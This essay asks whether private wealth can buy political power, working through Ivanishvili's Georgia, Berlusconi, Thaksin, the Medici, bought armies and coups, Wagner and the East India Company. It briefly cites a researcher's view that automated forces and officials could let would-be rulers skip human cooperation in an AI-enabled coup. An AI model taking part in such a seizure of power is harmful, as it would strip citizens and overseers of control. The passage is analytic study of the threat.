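Bidzina Ivanishvili comes from a small mining town in western Georgia and made his fortune in Russian banking and metals in the 1990s. Forbes estimated it at $6.4 billion in March 2012. That was around 40% of Georgia's GDP, which the World Bank series in FRED's *Gross Domestic Product for Georgia* puts at $15.5 billion for 2011 and $16.9 billion for 2012. Jamestown Foundation's *State Purchase with Made-in-Russia Money*, a hostile profile, overstated the share as more than half. A fortune equal to 40% of American GDP would be about $12 trillion, while Musk's is roughly 3% of American GDP. Shaun Walker, who interviewed Ivanishvili for The Independent, reported that his fortune was larger than Georgia's state budget.

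Ivanishvili was also popular before he founded a party. After leaving Russia he returned to his home village and paid for schools, theatres, churches and artists without ever appearing in public, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2011). Polls in 2008 and 2009 placed him among the three most popular people in the country, according to another Carnegie commentary (2011). On 7 October 2011 he announced that he would found a party and win the next parliamentary election. His money had built this popularity over years, and Bloomberg's three-month campaign could not have produced anything similar.

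President Mikheil Saakashvili's government fought back. His party controlled the executive, parliament, local government and most of the media. Within a year the authorities had stripped Ivanishvili of his citizenship and fined him tens of millions of dollars, according to The Moscow Times' *Georgia's Richest Man Runs for Country's Top Job* (2012). But parliament amended the constitution to let citizens of European Union countries who had lived in Georgia for five years stand for office. This covered Ivanishvili, who had a French passport.

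According to the critical commentary *Electoral Democracy*, Ivanishvili built a coalition of five small parties around his own, Georgian Dream, and paid for their campaigns. The International Election Observation's *Statement of Preliminary Findings and Conclusions* (2012) reported that the campaign often centred more on the advantages of incumbency on one side and private wealth on the other than on policies. The OSCE (2012), a European security organisation that monitors elections, judged the vote competitive but polarised. The coalition won about 55% of the vote, Saakashvili accepted defeat, and Ivanishvili became prime minister.

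Without Bidzina Ivanishvili's money, the Georgian opposition would probably have stayed divided and poor. But two weeks before the 2012 election, television channels broadcast videos of guards torturing prisoners, and thousands of people protested. President Mikheil Saakashvili had also been in power for more than eight years and had lost a war with Russia in 2008. Nobody can say how a less wealthy opponent would have done against him, so the election does not show that winning power in Georgia took a fortune equal to 40% of GDP.

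### Control without office

Ivanishvili resigned in November 2013 and has held no public office since. The Jamestown Foundation had warned that Georgia risked "state purchase" by one person with unmatched resources, whereas state capture usually involves several rich interests. A political party is an efficient way to purchase a state because a majority in parliament chooses the government, which appoints the people who run the police and the security service. Someone who controls the party does not have to bribe each official separately.

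Transparency International Georgia's *Oligarch Bidzina Ivanishvili* (2024) lists people who worked for Ivanishvili and have held senior government posts. Vakhtang Gomelauri, the interior minister, had been his bodyguard. Grigol Liluashvili, the head of the State Security Service, had managed companies for him, as had two former prime ministers. A former chief prosecutor had been his personal lawyer, and a former health minister his family doctor. JAMnews' *How does oligarch Bidzina Ivanishvili de facto rule Georgia?* adds that another former chief of his bodyguards led the service that protects state officials. This resembles the way Weber's lord used his household officials.

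In December 2023 Ivanishvili returned to the party as honorary chairman. The party amended its charter to give him the right to nominate the prime minister, and he replaced the prime minister within weeks.

Transparency International Georgia is a determined critic, and a list of Bidzina Ivanishvili's former employees does not prove that they take orders from him. Georgian Dream has denied that he makes the government's decisions. But his influence is also visible in public spending. In August 2018 he chaired the party but held no state office. That month he took a holiday in the mountain resort of Abastumani and decided to develop it. Six public agencies spent about $95 million there by the end of 2022, which Transparency International Georgia calculates was nearly 14 times as much as in the preceding years. Companies linked to him or to the party's donors received 83% of the money and gave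 about $500,000 back to the party, so public spending was helping to support a party built with private money.

Ivanishvili's associates are also replaceable. Gomelauri and Liluashvili both left their posts in 2025, and in January 2026 a court sentenced Irakli Garibashvili, who had twice been prime minister, to five years in prison for money laundering. These events could reflect infighting that Ivanishvili did not direct. Even so, neither the former prime minister nor the former security chief had a following strong enough to threaten the party after leaving.

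Ivanishvili's fortune has fallen from about 40% of Georgia's GDP, while his control has tightened. Sakartvelos Ambebi reports estimates of $4.9 billion from Forbes and $7.3 billion from Bloomberg, or between 16% and 24% of 2023 GDP. The scholars Gabriel Chubinidze and Stephen Jones still think his money underwrites his power, according to bne IntelliNews' *Billionaire Ivanishvili’s shadow rule pushes Georgia toward autocracy* (2025). The money certainly helps, but it probably mattered most in 2012, when he had to beat a government. Since then, he has been able to use the state's police, budget and contracts.

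### Georgia at the end of 2026

Georgian Dream claimed victory in the October 2024 parliamentary election, which the opposition called fraudulent. A month later the government suspended talks on joining the European Union, and the police violently suppressed the protests that followed. The United States imposed sanctions on Ivanishvili that December, and Reuters' *US imposes sanctions on Georgian ex-prime minister, billionaire Ivanishvili* (2024) described him as "widely seen as the country's de facto leader".

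The party has since asked the Constitutional Court to ban five opposition parties. Hearings began in October 2026, and the court has until June 2027 to rule, according to PRO TV Chișinău's *Protest de amploare la Tbilisi*. One of the party's members of parliament said the opposition must wait for the ruling to see which parties "will remain on the political scene", Fakti.bg's *“Georgian Dream” mobilizes its voters for 2028 as well* reports. The European Commission's 2026 report on Georgia raises the suspicion that the courts are used for repression, according to a summary in Apsny.ge's *Саакашвили*.

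On 28 November 2026, tens of thousands of people marched in Tbilisi to mark two years of protests. The government says it is defending Georgia's sovereignty against foreign interference, and Prime Minister Irakli Kobakhidze said he was ready to begin EU accession talks at once, according to HotNews.ro's *Manifestație pro-UE masivă în Georgia* (2026).

Chubinidze and Jones predict that the system will crumble in a crisis because it has no social base. They may underestimate its support. Georgian Dream claims to have won more than a million votes in 2024, in a country of 3.7 million people, and it would have considerable support even if some of those votes were fraudulent. It has also survived two years of street protest because the police have continued to obey. The party taxes, legislates and enforces the law, and Ivanishvili appears to have the final say over what it does. This makes Georgia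 the closest modern case of a private fortune leading to rule.

### Berlusconi and Thaksin

Silvio Berlusconi had a much smaller fortune relative to his country, but he entered politics when Italy's main parties were collapsing. From 1992, prosecutors uncovered so much bribery that the Christian Democrats and the Socialists, who had governed together for years, fell apart, leaving millions of conservative voters without a party. Berlusconi launched Forza Italia in January 1994 and won the election two months later. He already had a national sales force in Publitalia, his advertising company, and its managers chose candidates and organised local clubs.

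Silvio Berlusconi owned Italy's three main private television channels. *The Political Legacy of Entertainment TV* (Durante, Pinotti and Tesei, 2019) compared towns that received his channels before 1985, when they carried only light entertainment, with towns that received them later. In 1994 his party, Forza Italia, won 21% of the vote nationally and did about one percentage point better in the early towns than in the later ones. The comparison doesn't capture any effect his news programmes had across all towns during the campaign, but it suggests that television was only part of the explanation for the party's success.

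Berlusconi had a party and a media empire and was prime minister three times, but he lost power each time by ordinary political means. An ally left his coalition in 1994, voters narrowly defeated him in 2006, and he resigned in 2011 after losing his majority during a debt crisis. He also never controlled the judges. His governments twice passed laws giving him immunity from prosecution while in office, and the Constitutional Court struck down both. In 2013 Italy's highest court of appeal upheld his conviction for tax fraud, and the Senate expelled him.

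Thaksin Shinawatra, a former police officer who became rich from telecommunications concessions, founded his party, Thai Rak Thai, in 1998, just after the Asian financial crisis had discredited the government. He recruited sitting members of parliament along with their local networks and offered voters cheap healthcare, village loans and debt relief for farmers. He came to power in 2001, and in 2005 his party won about three-quarters of the seats. Nikhil Kalyanpur notes in *The Price of Power* that 13 of Thailand's 100 richest people were part of his administration.

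Thaksin tried to gain the army's loyalty by promoting relatives and former classmates, including a cousin who became army chief. But many senior officers were loyal to the monarchy, and the army removed him in September 2006 while he was in New York. A tribunal dissolved his party the next year, and in 2010 the Supreme Court confiscated about $1.4 billion of his family's money. His allies still won the elections of 2007 and 2011, the second under his sister Yingluck. Money had helped Thaksin win his supporters, but many stayed loyal because of what his government had done for them. Their votes returned his allies to office but could not make the army or the courts accept the result, and the army staged another coup in 2014.

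### The Medici

The Medici dominated Florence for 60 years in a similar way to Ivanishvili in Georgia. After taking control in 1434, Cosimo de' Medici, whose bank served the papacy, held the republic's highest post only three times, for two months each time. Florence chose its officials by drawing names from bags, and his allies controlled which names went in.

John Padgett and Christopher Ansell explained Cosimo de' Medici's rise in *Robust Action and the Rise of the Medici* (1993) by mapping marriages, business partnerships and patronage among Florence's leading families. The Medici married into old families from other districts but did business mostly with newer families in their own. The two groups had few ties to each other, so they could act together only through the Medici. The rival families had intermarried so much that several men had a claim to lead them, and none of these men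 could give the others orders.

This difference was decisive in September 1434, when a government newly drawn by lot was about to recall Cosimo from exile. Rinaldo degli Albizzi called his allies to arms to prevent it. They arrived slowly, argued and began to go home, while the Medici's supporters gathered quickly. Palla Strozzi, the richest man in Florence according to the 1427 tax census, came with hardly any followers and soon left. The new government banished both Rinaldo and Palla.

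The Medici network worked well against other Florentines but could not stop a foreign army. When Charles VIII of France invaded in 1494, Cosimo's great-grandson Piero surrendered the republic's fortresses without its consent, and the citizens expelled the family. The bank, which had been failing for years, collapsed. Spanish troops brought the Medici back in 1512.

### Which conditions matter

These tycoons all had a fortune that was large relative to the economy, an organisation of followers, and a legal route to office, and they all faced weak parties or rival factions. Comparing them with people who lacked one of these conditions helps show how much each matters.

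A tycoon can win office without a fortune that is large relative to the country's economy. When Berlusconi and Thaksin won in 2001, Forbes valued Berlusconi's fortune at about $10 billion and Thaksin's at a little over $1 billion, each around 1% of his country's GDP. The size of Ivanishvili's fortune mattered because the government attacked it. Fines of tens of millions of dollars would have ended most campaigns, but they cost him only about 1% of his wealth. He could also fund almost the whole opposition himself, so his allies had no other source of money.

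Frank Stronach, a car-parts billionaire, founded his own party in 2012 in Austria, where the existing parties were strong. He spent heavily and recruited members of parliament from other parties, but his party won only 5.7% of the vote in 2013 and was gone by the next election. The strength of Austria's parties was not his only problem, since he was 81 and performed badly on television. But Krcmaric and colleagues name eight billionaires who became president or prime minister, and five of them had founded their own parties. Donald Trump instead took over an existing party, whose leaders could not keep him out of its primaries. A tycoon's chances depend on how easily an outsider can enter a party or replace it.

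Georgia also provides the best test of how much organisation matters. Badri Patarkatsishvili, another billionaire who had made his money in Russia, ran for president against Saakashvili in January 2008. He owned a popular television channel but had no coalition or party comparable to Ivanishvili's. The police raided the channel, and the authorities released recordings in which he appeared to offer an official $100 million to help bring down the government. He won about 7% of the vote. Saakashvili was also more popular then than in 2012, so organisation does not explain the whole difference between the two challengers' results.

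China's billionaires hold more seats than those of any other country, but they have no legal route to power because the Communist Party decides who governs, and campaign spending cannot change its choice. In Georgia, Saakashvili's government left Ivanishvili a legal route to power in 2012. If the Constitutional Court bans the five parties, Ivanishvili's party, Georgian Dream, will have closed that route to most of its opponents.

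All four conditions concern how a rich person wins office. How long he stays in power depends more on whether he controls the people who can remove him. Thaksin won larger majorities than Ivanishvili did in 2012 but never had reliable command of the army, and Berlusconi could not stop the courts. Ivanishvili gained authority over the police and prosecutors by winning an election, then put his own employees in charge of them.

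## Why hired soldiers rarely deliver a state

A rich person can try to buy soldiers instead of winning an election, as the Roman senator Didius Julianus did in AD 193. On 28 March, about 200 men of the Praetorian Guard, the emperor's bodyguard, broke into the palace and killed the emperor Pertinax. Pertinax's father-in-law, Sulpicianus, was in the guard's camp and asked the soldiers to make him emperor. Julianus, a wealthy former consul, came to the gates and made a rival offer.

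Cassius Dio's *Roman History* (translated 1927) describes soldiers carrying bids between the two rival bidders. The price had reached 20,000 sesterces per soldier when Julianus raised it by 5,000 in a single bid. The guards let him in and proclaimed him emperor. Livius' *Didius Julianus (2)* equates 20,000 sesterces with eight years' pay, though common estimates of a guardsman's wage put it nearer five. If the guard had between 5,000 and 10,000 men, the winning bid came to between 125 and 250 million sesterces, compared with the one million Pertinax had found in the treasury when he took power.

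The nineteenth-century historian Barthold Niebuhr doubted that there was a real auction, but according to an article on Perseids, hardly any ancient event has better evidence, because Dio was in Rome and attended the senate that night. Dio was not at the camp, however, so his account of the bidding is second-hand. The sources agree that Julianus offered more than money. He warned the guards that Sulpicianus might avenge Pertinax. According to Herodian's *History of the Roman Empire since the Death of Marcus Aurelius* (translated 1961), they rejected Sulpicianus for that reason, so he might have lost even with an equal bid.

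Paying the guard was normal. Marcus Aurelius and his co-emperor gave about 20,000 sesterces a man in 161 and then ruled for years. But Julianus had little support beyond the guard. Crowds threw stones at him and called on Pescennius Niger, the governor of Syria, to save them. Niger, Septimius Severus on the Danube and Clodius Albinus in Britain each commanded three legions, or roughly 15,000 citizen soldiers, plus many foreign troops. Severus, who was closest to Rome, kept Albinus from opposing him by naming him his deputy, won over almost all the European provinces and marched on Italy.

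Julianus had paid for soldiers who could not fight a frontier army. The Historia Augusta's *The Life of Didius Julianus* (1921) reports that the guards disliked active service so much that they hired substitutes to do their duties. Dio recalls senators laughing at sailors who could not drill and elephants that threw off their riders. The men Julianus sent to stop Severus changed sides. Severus then wrote to the guards that he would not harm them if they kept the peace and handed over Pertinax's killers. They arrested the killers, the senate condemned Julianus to death, and a soldier killed him in the palace after a reign of 66 days.

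The ancient sources disagree about whether Julianus paid the guards what he had promised. The Historia Augusta says he paid 30,000 sesterces a man, more than he had bid, while Herodian claims he deceived them. Even if he paid in full, the guards had no reason to die for him once they had the money. Severus executed the ringleaders and banished the rest from Italy.

### Why officers join the likely winner

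In *Seizing Power* (2014), the political scientist Naunihal Singh argues that a coup is a coordination game, in which each person's best choice depends on what they expect the others to do. This would explain why soldiers abandon one side all at once. Singh rejects the earlier views that a coup is a battle, which the stronger or more skilful side wins, or a kind of election among officers, which the more popular side wins. He compiled a list of 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000, about half of them successful, and interviewed officers who had taken part in coups in Ghana.

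As Orbach (2017) explains in *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups*, both sides in a coup want to govern the country and so want to avoid a civil war. Officers also don't want to shoot their colleagues or lose their own men in a hopeless fight. They therefore join the side they think most other officers will join. Most of the Ghanaian officers Singh interviewed said their political beliefs had little to do with their decision.

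An army can therefore obey a government that most of its officers dislike, because each expects the rest to obey. For the same reason, a minority can win. In AXRP's interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson, a researcher at the Forethought institute, gives the example of plotters with a tenth of the army who seize the main buildings, silence the senior commanders and announce on the radio that the army supports them. The other soldiers may prefer the old government, but they cannot safely ask each other, and when nobody objects, the announcement seems true. Singh calls this "making a fact", which is why plotters hurry to capture broadcasting stations.

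A simple model with invented numbers shows how little a bribe can do by itself. Suppose an officer will lose *L* if he is on the losing side, whichever side that is, and thinks the coup will succeed with probability *p*. His expected loss is (1 − *p*)*L* if he joins the coup and *pL* if he stays loyal. A bribe *B*, paid in advance, makes joining worthwhile only if *B* is greater than (1 − 2*p*)*L*. If *L* is worth 30 years' pay and he gives the coup a 10% chance, he needs a bribe of more than 24 years' pay. At 40% he needs more than six years' pay, and from 50% upwards he hardly needs a bribe.

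A rich plotter would therefore do best to raise *p*, the officers' belief that the coup will succeed. Bribing many officers would raise it if each knew about the other bribes. But telling them all would also inform any officer who wants to warn the government. Each officer could also take the money and report the plot, a choice the model leaves out.

The failed Soviet coup of August 1991 illustrates how much expectations matter. Its leaders included the defence minister and the head of the KGB, and they had far more troops than their opponent, the Russian president Boris Yeltsin. Yeltsin's side persuaded the public and the army that soldiers were deserting the plotters in large numbers. The plotters began to doubt that their troops would obey, cancelled an attack on the Russian parliament and gave up.

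Singh's critics think he goes too far in dismissing loyalty and belief. Beth Rabinowitz, in The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power*, points to a 1967 coup attempt in Ghana that Singh cites in support of his theory. The plotters controlled the information reaching senior officers, but middle-ranking officers loyal to the government arrested them. Orbach objects that seven of Singh's eight case studies come from Ghana, and he adds cases from other countries. Junior officers occupied central Tokyo in February 1936, and some generals sympathised with them until the emperor, whom the army regarded as divine, ordered it to put the rebellion down. In Turkey in 2016, plotters seized a television station and broadcast from it, as Singh would advise, but President Erdoğan reached the public through a mobile phone and crowds surrounded the tanks.

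These objections are reasonable, but they do not improve a rich outsider's position. If officers back the side they expect to win, the outsider must convince them that he is winning. He must also overcome any loyalty they feel to an emperor or an elected president.

### What rank and position add

Singh finds that coups led by higher-ranking officers are more likely to succeed. Generals can give orders and control what other officers hear. They can call the other commanders to a meeting, announce that everyone has agreed to the coup and wait to see whether anyone dares to object.

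Albrecht, Koehler and Schutz (*Coup Agency and Prospects for Democracy*, 2021) measured a similar difference for 477 coup attempts between 1950 and 2017. They separated "elite officers", who already belonged to the political leadership as defence ministers, service chiefs or junta members, from "combat officers", who did not.

| Who led the attempt | Attempts | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
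| Elite officers | 191 | 146 | 76.4% |
| Combat officers | 286 | 83 | 29.0% |
| All | 477 | 229 | 48.0% |

The division between combat and elite officers depends on political position, which usually goes with rank. Albrecht and colleagues count Gamal Abdel Nasser, an Egyptian colonel, as a combat officer when he helped overthrow the king in 1952. By 1954 he belonged to the ruling junta, so they count him as an elite officer when he pushed aside its leader, General Naguib.

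Plotters choose when to move, and senior officers can often tell when a government is about to fall, so the 76.4% is not the chance that any general would have if he tried. *When Coups Win* (Capozza, 2026) argues that the success rate of coups therefore measures how much risk plotters will accept, and is a poor measure of how strong governments are. In Capozza's model, an actor's weight in a coup comes from arms, command and closeness to the centre of power, and extra people without these add nothing. So a patron would gain less by hiring a thousand more men than by recruiting the commander of the capital's garrison.

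The Colpus dataset, which John Chin, David Carter and Joseph Wright published in 2021, covers coup attempts since 1946. Using this dataset, Timoneda reports that about half of the attempts failed and nearly three-quarters took place in dictatorships. Colpus counts an event as a coup attempt only if members of the ruling regime, the armed forces or the security services carry it out. Powell and Thyne (2011) similarly require the plotters to be elites within the state apparatus, although some older definitions allow them to be mercenaries.

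The familiar finding that about half of coups succeed therefore applies to coups by insiders. A rich person with no post in the state appears in these data at most through an insider who acts for him. He must first find that insider, and those most able to carry out a coup need his help least. A general who can take the government on his own has little reason to hand it to a businessman, and taking it also gives him control of the courts and the police. Like the owner of a bottleneck asset in Teece's theory, he can keep most of the gain.

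### Private expeditions

Some backers have paid for a small outside force instead of using the serving army. Samuel Zemurray, a banana importer in New Orleans, did this successfully in Honduras, where he had bought land and relied on tax concessions. In 1910 the American State Department was arranging for J. P. Morgan's bank to refinance Honduras's foreign debt. The plan would put Americans in charge of collecting the country's customs duties, and Zemurray expected to lose his concessions.

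Zemurray backed Manuel Bonilla, a former president of Honduras whom rivals had overthrown in 1907, and helped him obtain guns and the *Hornet*, a former navy yacht. Lee Christmas, an American mercenary who had served Bonilla for years, led the fighting. Only a small party sailed in December 1910, but Hondurans joined it after it landed. On 25 January 1911 the rebels captured the port of La Ceiba. An American diplomat then arranged a ceasefire. President Miguel Dávila resigned in favour of a provisional president, and Bonilla won an election later that year.

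Honduras's congress rejected the Morgan loan, and Bonilla's government gave Zemurray land and exemptions from duties. Rich Cohen, in his biography *The Fish That Ate the Whale* (2012), writes that the government also agreed to borrow $500,000 to repay him for the revolution, which gives a rough idea of the cost. Zemurray got a very good return, but he had paid for one side of an existing political conflict, and Bonilla, who led that side, already had followers and a plausible claim to the presidency. The United States could have stopped the rebellion but chose to mediate. Zemurray gained great influence over the new government but held no office in it and did not command its army.

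The mercenary Bob Denard went further in the Comoros, a small island state off East Africa. In May 1978 he landed with about 50 men, overthrew President Ali Soilih and restored a former president, Ahmed Abdallah, who had helped pay for the expedition while in exile. Denard then stayed for more than a decade as the real commander of the presidential guard, which South Africa financed. But he still needed Abdallah as president and depended on money from abroad. Abdallah died in a shooting in 1989, with Denard in the room. Within weeks, French troops arrived and made Denard leave.

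In 2004 Simon Mann, a former British special forces officer, planned to replace Teodoro Obiang, the president of oil-rich Equatorial Guinea, with the exiled politician Severo Moto. Most accounts put the budget at a few million dollars. South African intelligence knew of the plot weeks in advance, and warnings reached the British government by January. On 7 March about 60 of Mann's men landed in Zimbabwe to collect weapons, and the authorities arrested them and Mann. Police in Equatorial Guinea arrested an advance party soon afterwards, and Obiang was still president twenty years later. Mark Thatcher, the son of former British prime minister Margaret Thatcher, pleaded guilty under South Africa's anti-mercenary law over money for a helicopter.

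The Venezuelan landing of May 2020 had even less chance of success. Jordan Goudreau, a former American special forces soldier who ran a security company, had signed an agreement in 2019 with representatives of the opposition leader Juan Guaidó to remove President Nicolás Maduro for about $213 million. The opposition paid only about $50,000 before it withdrew. Around 60 men, nearly all of them Venezuelan deserters, went ahead from Colombia in two boats. Colombian police had already seized some of their weapons, a leading ally of Maduro had described the plot on television, and the Associated Press had published a detailed account two days before the landing. Venezuelan forces killed several of the men and captured most of the rest.

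| Attempt | Money | Force | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rome, 193 | 25,000 sesterces bid per guardsman | The Praetorian Guard | Julianus reigned for 66 days |
| Honduras, 1911 | About $500,000, judging by the repayment | A small party, then local rebels | Bonilla became president and rewarded Zemurray |
| Comoros, 1978 | Exiles' money, amount uncertain | About 50 mercenaries | Abdallah became president and Denard ran his guard |
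| Equatorial Guinea, 2004 | A few million dollars | About 70 men | Arrests before any fighting |
| Venezuela, 2020 | About $50,000 paid of $213 million agreed | About 60 men | Deaths and captures on landing |

Five cases are too few to establish a rule, and the list omits plots that ended quietly. But the amount of money does not explain which of these five succeeded. Bonilla and Abdallah had both been president before, so officials and soldiers knew whom they would serve. Their countries were poor and had weak armed forces, and the most influential foreign power, the United States in Bonilla's case and France in Abdallah's, did not intervene to save the government. The attempt in Equatorial Guinea, also a small country, failed after its government was warned, and the failed attempt in Venezuela was against a state with more than 100,000 soldiers.

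A small force has to rely on surprise, and buying a bigger one makes surprise harder. Suppose each person who knows about a plot has a 2% chance of giving it away, independently of the others. The plot then has a 36% chance of staying secret if 50 people know about it (0.98⁵⁰), and a 13% chance if 100 do. Investors, arms dealers and pilots all count towards the total. Involving more people is one way that extra spending can alert the state and cancel its own benefit, as in the invented chain of probabilities.

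### Governing after the soldiers have won

Capturing a president or his palace does not give anyone a working government. Albrecht and colleagues count a coup as successful if the plotters hold power for ten days. Julianus's 66 days would meet that standard, though the armies in the provinces never obeyed him. The senate confirmed him because armed guards surrounded its building, and it stopped supporting him when the guards did.

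In January 2026 American forces did what the men of 2020 had hoped to do in Venezuela and captured Maduro. Even with the resources of the world's strongest military, removing him left the party, the ministries and the army in place. His vice-president, Delcy Rodríguez, took over as acting president, and most officials stayed in their posts.

New rulers also need civilians to collect taxes and keep banks, ports and power stations running. Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that became so unpopular across society that it handed power back to civilians. Davidson thinks automated forces and officials could weaken this constraint, but every ruler discussed here had to rely on people. Zemurray and Denard avoided much of the problem by leaving the presidency to a local politician, who could then make his own decisions.

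### Wallenstein's borrowed army

The largest private armies have usually grown by working for a state. The East India Company's army, for example, fought under a royal charter. The leading European case is Albrecht von Wallenstein, a Bohemian nobleman who became rich in the 1620s by buying estates that Holy Roman Emperor Ferdinand II had confiscated from rebels. In 1625, during the Thirty Years' War, Wallenstein offered to raise an army for Ferdinand, who could not afford one. The army began with about 24,000 men and within a few years had more than 100,000 on paper.

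Wallenstein's own fortune could not have supported so many soldiers. His banker, Hans de Witte, raised loans across Europe, and his colonels recruited regiments partly with their own money. Wallenstein repaid them from "contributions", regular payments that his army forced occupied towns and territories to make. He could demand them as the emperor's general, so he depended on his commission as well as on his soldiers. In 1630 the German princes who elected the emperors made Emperor Ferdinand dismiss him. Wallenstein went without resisting, and de Witte, who could no longer recover his loans, killed himself.

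Ferdinand recalled Wallenstein after Sweden's army defeated his other forces. By the winter of 1633–34 Wallenstein was negotiating with the emperor's enemies on his own account, and his officers suspected that he meant to change sides. In January 1634 nearly 50 of them signed a pledge to stand by him. Ferdinand secretly dismissed him again and released the army from its duty to obey him. Within weeks his leading generals went over to the emperor, and most of the army followed. Wallenstein fled to the town of Eger with a small escort, and on 25 February some of his own officers killed him there.

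The pledge did little to bind the officers once Emperor Ferdinand had declared Wallenstein a traitor. They had lent money to raise their regiments and needed a ruler who could repay them. Wallenstein could no longer do so without an imperial office. Ferdinand could, and he gave parts of Wallenstein's confiscated estates to the men who had deserted and killed him as a reward.

### Wagner's march on Moscow

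Yevgeny Prigozhin's Wagner group depended even more on the Russian state. Prigozhin had grown rich from government catering contracts. Wagner appeared in 2014, fought in Ukraine and Syria, and later guarded governments and mines in Africa. During the full-scale invasion of Ukraine it grew to about 50,000 fighters, some 40,000 of them convicts, according to an American estimate of January 2023. Prigozhin needed the state's permission to recruit in prisons, and only the state could grant the pardons he promised.

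After the mutiny, President Vladimir Putin said that the state had paid about 86 billion roubles, roughly $1 billion, for Wagner's wages and bonuses in the year to May 2023. He said Prigozhin's catering company had earned another 80 billion roubles from supplying the army over the same period. Putin had a reason to present the force as the state's own at that moment, and his government had denied any connection with it for years. But Prigozhin's own complaints support the view that Wagner depended on the state. During the battle for Bakhmut, he repeatedly accused the defence ministry of withholding ammunition, which he could not get in such quantities from anyone else.

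In June 2023 the defence ministry ordered all irregular units to sign contracts with it by 1 July, which would have ended Prigozhin's independent command. On the night of 23 June he accused the ministry of attacking his camps and sent his men into Russia. By morning they held the military headquarters in Rostov-on-Don, from which Russia was directing much of the war. A column drove north towards Moscow and, by Prigozhin's account, came within 200 kilometres of it. He claimed to have 25,000 men, though estimates of how many took part were several times lower.

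Many soldiers and police stood aside, but no regular army unit publicly joined the mutiny. The troops in Rostov let Wagner's men take the headquarters without a fight, and ground forces did little to block the column for most of its journey. The air force attacked the column, and Wagner shot down several aircraft, killing more than ten airmen. General Sergei Surovikin, the senior commander closest to Prigozhin, recorded a video telling the fighters to stop. Regional governors declared their loyalty to Putin, and Chechen units set out to confront the mutineers.

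Singh's theory explains much of this. Officers who were unsure of the outcome had good reason to wait. To win them over, Prigozhin needed to convince them that he had already won. But he denied attempting a coup and said he only wanted to remove the defence minister and the chief of the general staff, so officers had no new government to support. On television that morning, Putin called the march treason and promised punishment. That evening Prigozhin accepted a deal that the president of Belarus had negotiated and turned his men around.

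Wagner's fighters had obeyed Prigozhin even against their own state, so he had real command of them as well as the means to pay them. The state then dismantled the force. Wagner handed over more than 2,000 pieces of military equipment within three weeks. On 23 August 2023, Prigozhin and Dmitry Utkin, Wagner's military commander, died when their aircraft crashed north of Moscow. Western officials suspected an explosion on board, and the Kremlin denied responsibility. Some fighters signed contracts with the defence ministry or joined the National Guard. The ministry also formed the Africa Corps, which absorbed many of Wagner's fighters and replaced Wagner in Mali in 2025.

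## How the East India Company gained and lost an empire

The English East India Company kept its army for more than a century and used it to win most of India, whereas Wallenstein and Prigozhin lost their armies soon after they turned on the states that employed them. London merchants founded the Company in 1600 to buy spices. By the mid-1850s it governed two-thirds of the Indian subcontinent, according to the National Army Museum's *Armies of the East India Company*. In 1858 the Company gave up its territory and soldiers to the British government without a fight.

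The East India Company ruled more people than any other private business has, so it seems to be the best evidence that money can buy political control. Whether it supports that claim depends on where the money for the conquest came from.

### Powers on loan from the Crown

On 31 December 1600 Elizabeth I granted the Company a monopoly of English trade east of the Cape of Good Hope, at first for 15 years. The Portuguese and Dutch attacked competitors in those waters, and the Crown could not afford to protect the Company's ships there, so it let the merchants protect themselves. From 1661 the Company could raise its own ships and soldiers and make war or peace, according to Inkstick Media's *The Company and the State*. It also held courts and coined money, and from 1668 it governed Bombay, which Charles II leased to it for £10 a year.

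*Outsourcing Empire*, by Phillips and Sharman, classes the East India Company as a company-state, a trading firm run for profit whose charter gave it sovereign powers to wage war, make peace and govern. The Crown had only delegated those powers and could refuse to renew the charter. The directors also lived in London, within reach of English courts.

Philip Stern argues in *The Company-State* (2011) that the Company was already a government in the seventeenth century, when it taxed, judged and defended the people of its coastal towns. Historians had long described it as a trading firm that became a government almost by accident after 1757. In *Origins of Colonialism* (2025), the economic historian Tirthankar Roy agrees that the Company was a political kind of firm but doubts that this explains the empire. It was also a cautious business with shareholders to pay, and some of its directors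 thought colonisation was a waste of money.

Stern's evidence shows that some of the Company's leaders wanted to govern long before they were able to. In the 1680s, they tried to use force against the Mughal Empire, which ruled most of India.

### Defeat by a strong state

In 1686 Sir Josiah Child, who ran the Company, began a war with the Mughals to win lower duties and a fortified base in Bengal. He sent a fleet with several hundred soldiers. The Company could afford the expedition, but its share capital was about £740,000. *Rethinking the Origins of British India* (Roy, 2010) puts the yearly revenue of the Mughal provinces at £26 million around 1667, about 35 times the Company's capital, and at £38 million in 1707–09.

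Mughal troops drove the English out of their main trading station in Bengal. In the west, the Company seized Mughal ships, and an admiral serving Emperor Aurangzeb landed on Bombay in 1689 and besieged its fort for more than a year. When the Company asked for peace, Aurangzeb made it pay 150,000 rupees and return what it had taken, then let it trade again. Roy writes that the quarrel almost ended the Company's existence in India.

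Aurangzeb had reasons to be lenient. European trade brought in silver and customs duties, and European warships could attack the ships that carried Indian pilgrims towards Mecca. The Company could hurt him at sea, but he could hurt it on land, and it had no prospect of taking a province from him. About 70 years later, with much the same legal powers, it took Bengal, so neither its charter nor its merchants' money can alone explain why it could do so then and not earlier.

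### Soldiers for hire among weaker states

Aurangzeb spent his last decades on expensive wars in southern India. After he died in 1707, provincial governors sent less and less revenue to Delhi. Bengal, Awadh and Hyderabad became independent in practice. The Marathas, an alliance of military families from western India, sent armies far to the north and east to demand protection money.

Roy doubts that the Mughal collapse is enough to explain British rule. Mughal power was already declining in the 1720s, when a British empire was still a long way off, and the states that replaced the Mughals had far better armies than the Company. In Madras, around the middle of the century, the Company drew infantrymen from the doorkeepers and watchmen at its trading station.

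Roy thinks the explanation is taxation. The most warlike states were in dry inland regions where the land produced little, so they attacked richer neighbours for revenue. These wars used up the revenue of both sides, and threatened rulers looked for allies. The European companies had soldiers and a secure base on the coast, and they seemed less dangerous than a neighbouring king, at least at first.

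The French East India Company exploited this situation before its English rival. In the 1740s and 1750s its governor, Joseph-François Dupleix, lent trained troops to claimants to Indian thrones in return for money and land. But the French company was short of funds, its directors recalled Dupleix in 1754, and the British navy made it hard for France to supply its forces. The British captured Pondicherry, the French headquarters, in 1761.

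Both companies relied on sepoys, Indian infantrymen drilled by European officers. The drill gave the companies an early advantage, but Indian rulers soon hired European officers of their own. The English company's way of paying soldiers was harder to copy. As Roy explains, Indian rulers commonly gave military commanders the right to tax land in return for troops. Each commander paid his own men and could take them home if a battle went badly. Many other soldiers owned their horses and lived partly from plunder. When Haidar Ali, the ruler of Mysore, ran short of money, he paid his cavalry for fewer days and expected them to make up the difference by looting.

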